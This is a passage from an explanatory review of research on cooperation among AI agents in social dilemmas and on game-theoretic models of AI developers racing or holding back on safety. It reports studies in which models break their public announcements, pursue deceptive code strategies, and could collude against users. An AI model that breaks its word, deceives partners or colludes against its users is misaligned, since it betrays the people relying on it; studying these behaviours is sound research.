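GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, was an early test of restraint in which models drew on a shared resource that they could use up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models consistently exhausted the resource despite good intentions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game about contributing to a common fund. Each agent received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The fund grew by 60 per cent and was then shared equally, so with all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Before contributing, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and fine each other and a group without sanctions. An agent could spend 1 token to fine another agent 3. The prompts didn't tell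 the agents what to aim for. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | How often they chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% |
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% |
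| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, all contributed less than the other models. However, o3-mini contributed more on average when set to reason harder, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People fined each other more often than they rewarded each other, whereas Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for every fine.

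Fines may not do much to help models cooperate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared eleven models with people. People's contributions usually decline over repeated rounds, but without fines only one model's did, and seven models contributed more by the end. When models could pay to impose fines, contributions fell furthest among those that spent the most on them. This doesn't prove that fines caused the decline, since falling contributions may also have led models to impose more fines.

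*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used stories about serious risks instead of tokens. It contains 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of one of six games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Fifteen models played both sides of every scenario and reached the best joint outcome 61 per cent of the time overall. The table gives the results for seven of the models in the two games that matter most here.

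| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Cooperation should be easier in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, because it is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash did cooperate more often in the stag hunt, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less often, perhaps because they treated the safe option as the responsible one when the other side might fail. When different models played each other, results were 6 percentage points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

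### Whether models keep their promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would do. On average, the models departed from their announcements 57 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

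That figure makes the models look less trustworthy than they were. Many of the departures hurt nobody. For example, a model might announce that it would volunteer for a job, then step back because someone else had already offered. Models departed from their announcements 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38 per cent when their gain came at the group's expense. The experimenters also wrote the announcements, which makes them closer to a stranger's promise, and people in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises but not a stranger's.

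The same team removed this problem in a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick into groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude kept every announcement in a game like the Texas stag hunt, where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward, but broke 62 per cent in a game where one volunteer must give up some reward for the group.

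One of the six games was a prisoner's dilemma about a restaurant bill. Five diners split the bill equally, and each gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who orders the expensive dish while the rest order the cheap one gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. In groups of a single model, GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 per cent of their announcements, announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Llama agents broke 98 per cent, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they ended up cooperating almost perfectly.

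Where models broke their word most often, they had already written that they intended to do so in their private plans more than 90 per cent of the time. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say. A model's written plan also may not reflect how it actually makes decisions.

Mixing different models caused a bigger problem. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish if the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama averaged 0.82 among four GPT agents, who got 2.37 each, and only 0.02 among four Claude agents, who got 2.62 each. The gap lasted all ten rounds. People in the Manchester and Barcelona stag hunts at least learned whether promises predicted what others would do, but Llama kept relying on announcements that the other models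 did not treat as binding.

Honesty didn't necessarily lead to cooperation either. When Claude and GPT played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But each still got a payoff of only 2, because both were still ordering the expensive dish.

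A partner who always cooperates may also invite exploitation. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. Against a program that always cooperated, the model became much more likely to defect once it had identified this strategy in its reasoning.

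### Contracts, mediators and reputation

If models don't reliably keep promises, their users could change the rules of the game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in *CoopEval*. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. When a game was played only once and its rules were unchanged, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

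Two of the remedies relied on repeated play. In one, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. A 50 per cent chance is enough for cooperation to last with that study's prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In the other, partners changed every round, but players could see a new partner's record, sometimes along with the records of that partner's past partners.

The third remedy was a mediator with a published plan. In the meadow, its plan could be to dig for both neighbours if both left the decision to it, and to stay at home for a neighbour if only that one did. This works like the contract that takes effect only if both sign it. The fourth remedy was a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. For example, Anna and Ben could agree that anyone who stays at home while the other digs must give the other 2.5 points. A lone defector then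 gets 2.5 instead of 5, a lone digger gets 2.5 instead of 0, and each does better by digging whatever the other does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | After the less successful models had dwindled |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, the partner's own record only | 32% | – |
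| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Without new rules, this selection drove out the more cooperative models, but with repetition, a mediator or a contract, it led to almost complete cooperation. The result with these rules is encouraging because users will probably switch to whichever agents earn them the most.

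Reputation works well in theory but did badly here. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer with no record. Adding information about partners' partners didn't help, although the difference between the versions with and without it is within the margin of error. Reputation may work better if designers tell agents which behaviour counts as good, as in Krellner and Han's model, but Tewolde and colleagues left that for later research.

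Contracts produced the most cooperation but didn't divide the gains equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning gained 114 per cent of what it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 56 per cent.

Theory suggests why contracts might do both. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, and let them make formal contracts. They proved that if the agents can choose from enough different contracts and can see everything relevant to the game, every equilibrium is best for the group as a whole. (They consider only equilibria in which each player would still want to follow the plan at every later stage.)

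For example, suppose Anna can propose any contract and Ben can only accept or refuse. If he refuses, they each get 2. Anna does best with a contract that makes both of them dig and has Ben pay her 1.9, which leaves her with 5.9 and him with 2.1. Any contract that left the meadow undrained would produce a smaller total, so she couldn't get as much. Her best contract therefore makes the total as high as it can be, but she gets most of it.

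Agents that learn by trial and error might never find such an equilibrium, so Christoffersen and colleagues also developed a training method that, in their experiments, produced good results for the group. In practice, someone must still observe what the agents do and enforce the payments.

Merely describing an agreement in the prompt was less effective. Cobben and colleagues tested six models on scenarios with added text about a mediator, a contract or an exchange of messages. The mediator, which in this study only gave private recommendations, raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts that fixed the players' actions raised it by only 3.

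In the game of chicken, contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 per cent to 38 per cent, and messages raised it to 26 per cent, because models that were told the other driver would swerve often drove straight on. That is the best reply if the other driver really will swerve, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash. A promise of restraint can therefore make things worse if it reassures each side that the other will give way.

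### Reading each other's programs

AI agents can show each other the code that will make their decisions, whereas people can't inspect each other's intentions. The theory of program equilibrium shows that sharing code can sustain cooperation if each side understands what it reads. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models understand such code. They gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with gibberish.

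That could be accurate enough to make digging the better choice for Anna in the meadow example. Suppose Ben's agent digs if and only if it predicts that Anna's program will dig, and its predictions are right with probability *a*. Anna gets 4*a* on average if she submits a program that digs, and 2*a* + 5(1 − *a*) if she submits one that stays at home. Digging is better if *a* is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. But the 239 programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool the predictor.

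Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs and revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to use it where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. They then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

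The agents' programs relied most on reading the opponent's code at the start. Later they mainly responded to the opponent's past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies that returned cooperation for cooperation. Being able to read the code therefore made less difference than the theory might suggest, perhaps because repetition already gave the agents a reason to cooperate.

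### Copies that reason alike

If Anna and Ben use the same model, their agents will often make the same choice. Suppose Ben's agent copies Anna's with probability *b* and otherwise stays at home. Anna's agent can then expect 4*b* from digging and 2 from staying at home, so digging looks better if *b* is more than one half.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good argument. Followers of evidential decision theory accept it, because one agent's digging is evidence that the other will dig too. Followers of causal decision theory reply that Anna's agent doesn't cause Ben's agent to dig, so Anna's agent gets more by staying at home, whatever Ben's agent does.

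In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told its partner was 100 per cent similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100, which neither theory explains.

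The models weren't good at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores even when the prompt said that they came from random die rolls or coin tosses. Someone could exploit such an agent by claiming to resemble it. When the researchers calculated real scores from the models' answers to moral questions, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from a difficult exam, on which their answers differed much more, they almost always defected.

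Kundu and colleagues found that models cooperated much less on the basis of similarity when they had more than one partner. Similarity might have been expected to help especially in large groups, because if copies all act alike, none will fail to cooperate while the others do. Cooperation among agents also isn't always desirable, since agents that are loyal to each other can collude against their users or other outsiders.

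### Wording and training

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change how much a model cooperates even when the payoffs stay the same, so any measure of its cooperativeness has to be reported with the prompt. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 11 percentage points. When given only the numbers, the models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75 per cent of the stories but almost never in Tewolde and colleagues' single games, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar.

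Training also affects whether agents cooperate, though its effects are harder to isolate. Tewolde and colleagues found that models without a reasoning mode defected as consistently as reasoning models did, and suggested that this might be because developers now train both kinds on examples of written reasoning. A developer could train a model to be more cooperative, and every copy would change at once. But users who want an advantage could choose a different model or tell the cooperative one to serve only their interests. Tewolde and colleagues therefore prefer rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents.

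A developer can also replace a model entirely. The providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew them before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. If Anna's agent has kept its word for a year and then starts running on a new model, Ben has much less reason to rely on its record.

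## Models of AI developers who can race or hold back

The companies that build AI agents face a choice much like Anna and Ben's. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, can take time over safety or skip precautions and finish sooner. A developer that takes the time may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither depends on how likely a disaster is, whom it would hurt, and how soon developers would notice a rival speeding up.

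*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first AI, each with a reason to skimp on safety to win. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) used evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population as members copy whoever is doing well. The best-developed model of voluntary safety commitments uses the same method.

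### A race in which cutting corners is faster

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. A safe developer advances one step per round, and an unsafe one advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they split it if they tie. But if an unsafe developer wins or ties, there is a probability *r* that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

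Suppose *s* is 1.5, the race is 100 steps long and the prize is 10,000. Payoffs are per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. A safe winner needs 100 rounds and earns 100 per round, while an unsafe winner needs about 67 rounds and earns 150 per round if it escapes disaster. The table gives each developer's average payoff, leaving out some small earnings during the race.

| | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
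|---|---|---|
| **You are safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **You are unsafe** | 150(1 − *r*) | 75(1 − *r*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 50 > 75(1 − *r*), that is, if the risk *r* is above one third. For any speed *s*, the condition is *r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Each developer may still cut corners. If the rival is safe, cutting corners has the higher payoff until the risk of disaster reaches about 67 per cent. If the rival is unsafe, a safe developer gets almost nothing, so cutting corners has the higher payoff unless disaster is nearly certain. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33 and 67 per cent, and in a stag hunt when it is higher.

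Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who tend to copy those with higher payoffs, and occasionally try something new, rather than working any of this out. The risk-dominant choice, the one with the higher average payoff against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, tends to spread in such a population. Safety is that choice if 50 + 0 is more than 150(1 − *r*) + 75(1 − *r*), so the risk *r* must be above seven ninths, or 78 per cent. The general condition is *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, derive both thresholds and call the range between them the dilemma zone.

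| Risk of disaster | Game | Better for both developers | Tends to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners always pays | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe |

The dilemma zone therefore contains two different problems, one above a risk of 67 per cent and one below it. At a risk of 70 per cent, a developer should be safe if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will be, and at 75 per cent it needs to be only 60 per cent sure. A believable exchange of promises could provide that confidence. But Aumann's objection applies here too. A developer that plans to be unsafe would still make the promise, because it earns twice as much against a safe rival as against an unsafe one. Below 67 per cent, a developer does better by being unsafe even if it is certain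 that its rival will be safe, so a promise helps only if breaking it is penalised.

Threatening to retaliate doesn't deter a rival in this race, although Anna could use it to deter Ben in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Han and colleagues added developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move, the threshold for safety to spread stayed at 78 per cent. A rival who cuts corners in the first round is half a step ahead before these developers can respond, and matching its speed after that doesn't close the gap.

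"Better for both developers" also doesn't count harm to the public. If each disaster did as much harm to the public as to the developer, unsafe development would stop being better overall at a risk of 17 per cent rather than 33.

### Adding a voluntary commitment

A developer might punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share knowledge with it. In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues assumed that this also slows the punisher. They found that punishment made unsafe development less common in the dilemma zone. But when it slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppressed unsafe development when the risk was low, where both developers would have gained from going faster. Rewarding safe rivals by speeding them up avoided this side effect but was usually less effective in the dilemma zone.

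A regulator could avoid the problem by punishing unsafe development only when the risk is high enough, but nobody may know the risk of a new technology until many people are using it. In the 2021 paper's model, developers therefore choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, each can commit to safety at a small cost. Like Anna and Ben's contract, the commitment takes effect only if both accept it. Only developers who signed can then be slowed down for cutting corners.

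Developers follow one of five strategies, to which the table gives descriptive names.

| Strategy | Signs | If both have signed | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and slows down a violator | Unsafe |
| Passive signatory | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| False signatory | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | – | Safe |

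Open risk-takers became the most common type when the risk was low, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe outsiders in the upper part and at higher risks. In each range, most developers ended up doing what was best for the two racers together.

Comparing enforcers with open risk-takers shows why. When they meet, there is no agreement, so both cut corners and each gets 75(1 − *r*), the same as when two open risk-takers meet. Two enforcers get 50 each, minus the cost of committing. Leaving that cost aside, enforcers earn more than open risk-takers exactly when safety is better for both, which is when the risk *r* is above 33 per cent. A developer who refuses to sign can't take advantage of an enforcer's restraint, because the enforcer holds back only under an agreement.

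When the risk is low, the option to stay out of a commitment protects developers who openly take that risk, because enforcers can punish only those who broke their word. Without this option, enforcers could punish every unsafe developer and drive them out even when the risk was well below 33 per cent. The option is an advantage if the developers bear all the risk themselves. But if a disaster would also hurt other people, a developer that stays out can impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

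Signing an agreement does little good if enforcing it slows the enforcer too much. In one case that Han and colleagues examined, enforcement cut the violator's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the enforcer's from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer overtook the violator and won. In another case, the violator slowed by the same amount but the enforcer stopped completely. The violator won, so some signatories that broke the agreement survived.

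Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as a penalty that is less burdensome to impose. They also studied an outside institution that punishes violators without slowing down the developer that kept its word, and found similar results. Halving the institution's penalty made it less effective in the dilemma zone.

The argument depends on developers being able to learn from each other's results. They can learn that cutting corners is a mistake if they see some developers ruined and copy the rest. That assumption may be reasonable for products that fail one company at a time, but nobody could learn this way from a disaster that ended the race for everyone.

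### What people did in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race online. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

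A winner who had always chosen Unsafe then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk, and losers faced no such risk.

The table shows what players could expect if each made the same choice for the whole race. A player who was always safe against an unsafe rival would get 5.4 points in every version. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

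| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 56.4% |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. The other two versions are stag hunts. In the 60 per cent version, a player should always choose Safe if they are at least 68 per cent sure that their rival will too. In the 90 per cent version, they need to be only 3 per cent sure. Almost everyone should therefore have chosen Safe in the 90 per cent version, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

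Part of the explanation may be that players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the most dangerous version, that player would have only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and could expect about 99 points instead of 59. Because a narrow lead is enough to win, choosing Unsafe occasionally is tempting even when choosing it every round would be foolish.

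Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. They found no good evidence for either prediction. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 per cent version, which they added later, than in the other two.

In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had just done so. The statistical model planned in advance showed a weaker effect that narrowly missed significance. If people do copy unsafe choices, a single violation could lead to others and undo a shared commitment, much as absences spread among the ditch owners.

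The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. When only the rival had just chosen Safe, the estimates pointed the other way. The players also could not promise each other anything, so the experiment doesn't show how well a commitment would work.

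### When a shared disaster makes restraint pay

In Han and colleagues' model and the experiment based on it, only a developer that cuts corners can suffer the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead model two firms that care only about profit and assume that a disaster permanently ends profits for both. They ask when these firms would hold back without government intervention.

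In their model, each firm can choose any speed from zero to its maximum at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time. Each firm's profits grow with its own capabilities and shrink as its rival's grow.

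Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent (all percentages here are continuous rates). Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster beyond the safe limit is a constant rate per year. If both firms race at full speed from the safe limit, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year until disaster strikes. If both keep level with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster.

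| Yearly risk beyond the safe limit | What can last in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not both firms always racing |

The lower limit is the extra growth the two firms get when both race. If the risk is smaller than that, both would rather race than pace, so the threat of a race can't hold either firm to a promise to pace.

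The upper limit comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the safe pace, its profits grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 20, before counting what it loses from the rival's progress, but it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the risk is above 10 per cent, even though the rival keeps racing.

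More generally, let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed. The two limits are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If safety knowledge advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of half, the limits would fall to 2 and 4 per cent, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. When the risk rises as firms go further past the safe limit, Fudenberg and Koh replace the constant rate with one that makes racing as attractive as it is under the rising risk.

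Between the limits, the firms can both pace and threaten to race forever if either speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the risk never exceeds the upper limit, this works exactly when, at every point, each firm would do at least as well if both paced as if both raced. A firm that speeds up gains no head start because its rival sees this and responds immediately, whereas Anna could gain a day's advantage before Ben retaliated.

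The middle range is therefore a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens should race too. A shared commitment could help by giving each firm reason to expect the other to pace, and it wouldn't need a separate penalty. But if the firms are already too far beyond the safe limit, they would rather keep racing, because they would lose too much growth and stay in danger for too long while waiting for safety knowledge to catch up.

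A firm may also be able to hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and the rival can never close that lead. The table continues the example, with firms discounting future profits by 15 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk beyond the safe limit | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
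|---|---|
| 5% | No delay |
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

If profits, risks and discounting all moved ten times as fast, these delays would be a tenth as long. Near the lower limit, even a short delay can end the firms' restraint, but outside evaluators with access to unreleased models might preserve it. The analysis assumes that an AI model creates neither profit nor danger until it is released. However, developers can use a model internally before releasing it, so secret progress may be both more profitable and more dangerous than the analysis assumes.

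### When each lab counts only part of the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also assumes that a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake in the future, but is much less optimistic about voluntary restraint. In the model, three labs advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger but lowers a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

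Suppose one of three labs considers taking a month longer. By Gan's figures, it would lose 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff from waiting and another 2.5 per cent because a rival would be more likely to win the prize. But each lab accounts for only a third of the total danger, so the lab should accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would raise their chance of survival by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent of its current level.

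A rule that delayed all three labs together would leave their chances of winning the prize unchanged. Another month's delay would be worthwhile if it raised their chance of survival by just 0.25 per cent. Gan calls the rule that maximises the labs' combined payoffs a common rule. A rule that also counted harm to the public might be stricter.

| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
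|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | – | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(Even a share of 0.06 per cent is enough to finish eventually, because Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months.)

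The 75 per cent in the first row is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would choose to spend 50 per cent on capabilities. The model then calculates what would change under other arrangements. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent instead, Gan finds that a common rule would reduce it to 3.8 per cent. The common rule does better in both cases, but neither is a forecast of how dangerous AI development will be.

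If one lab holds back alone, it achieves only about 27 per cent of what the common rule would. The other two labs slow down somewhat but keep racing each other. If all three promised to spend 0.06 per cent, each would still gain by breaking its promise. The labs in this model are therefore in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and a voluntary pledge wouldn't hold.

A pledge to do more safety research would help, but less than one might expect. In the main case, labs spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety. Gan also calculated the outcome if every lab had to spend 25 per cent.

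| Share spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With 25 per cent going to safety, the racing labs spend the other 75 per cent on capabilities and nothing on serving customers. Extra safety makes speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster, which cancels some of the safety benefit. A commitment to safety research is therefore a poor substitute for a commitment to limit speed.

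Gan also finds that which of the two causes of racing matters more depends on how dangerous racing is to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 per cent, it would fall to 12 per cent if finishing first didn't improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. It would fall to 33 per cent if labs still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger that its own research added. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, making labs account for the full danger would reduce it more.

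In the main case, adding labs raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four or five, even though Gan assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if all of them keep to the same pace. Publishing every discovery immediately would lower that chance. No lab could then get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its research created, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. For this to work, labs would have to publish everything without delay, and foreign rivals could use the results too.

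### Why the models disagree

The models recommend different kinds of commitment because they make different assumptions about the race.

| | Han and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in a race | Two, drawn from a population of 100 | Two | Three in the main case |
| Reward for being ahead | The whole prize | Higher profits for as long as the lead lasts | A better chance of the prize |
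| Who suffers in a disaster | The developer that cut corners | Both firms | Every lab |
| When rivals can respond | After one round | Immediately, or after a fixed delay | Never |
| What can sustain restraint | An agreement with penalties for violators | The threat of a race, if the risk is high enough | A rule that binds every lab |

The most important difference between the two 2026 theory papers is probably how soon rivals can respond. Gan's labs choose a speed once, so a lab that breaks a pledge keeps its advantage. If the labs could see each other's research and change speed at any time, the threat of returning to a race might hold them to a slower pace, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Fudenberg and Koh's firms could hide their progress for long enough, it would take something stronger than that threat to hold them to a slower pace, unless the risk was very high.

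Information is dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* but helpful to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, perhaps because the firms can keep adjusting their speed. In the earlier model, each team chooses its level of caution once. A team that learns a rival is close behind may take more risks, but it can't promise to slow down if the rival does. For Fudenberg and Koh's firms, seeing a rival's progress also makes it possible to reward restraint and respond to violations.

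The size of the prize determines how much a short lead is worth. In Han and colleagues' model, a lead of half a step can decide the race, so retaliating in the next round is too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits after one falls behind, so each still has something to lose if the other responds by racing. Developers should therefore find a commitment easier to keep if they expect the market to have room for several of them than if they expect one winner to take everything.

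Sharing the harm doesn't by itself make developers cautious enough. In Gan's model, each lab considers what it could lose itself but ignores what the others would lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the danger is small compared with the profits. None of these models counts harm to the public as a loss to the developers. If developers would rather race together than slow down together, even a reliable commitment among themselves can't help, and any pressure to slow down has to come from outside.

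## What AI developers have pledged and what they have done

Governments have put some pressure on developers by asking them for public promises. The largest companies have made three sets of promises since 2023, two at the White House and one at a summit in Seoul, and several have written their own safety policies. Rivals can rely on such promises only if someone would notice a breach and the company responsible would lose something by it.

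### The White House commitments of 2023

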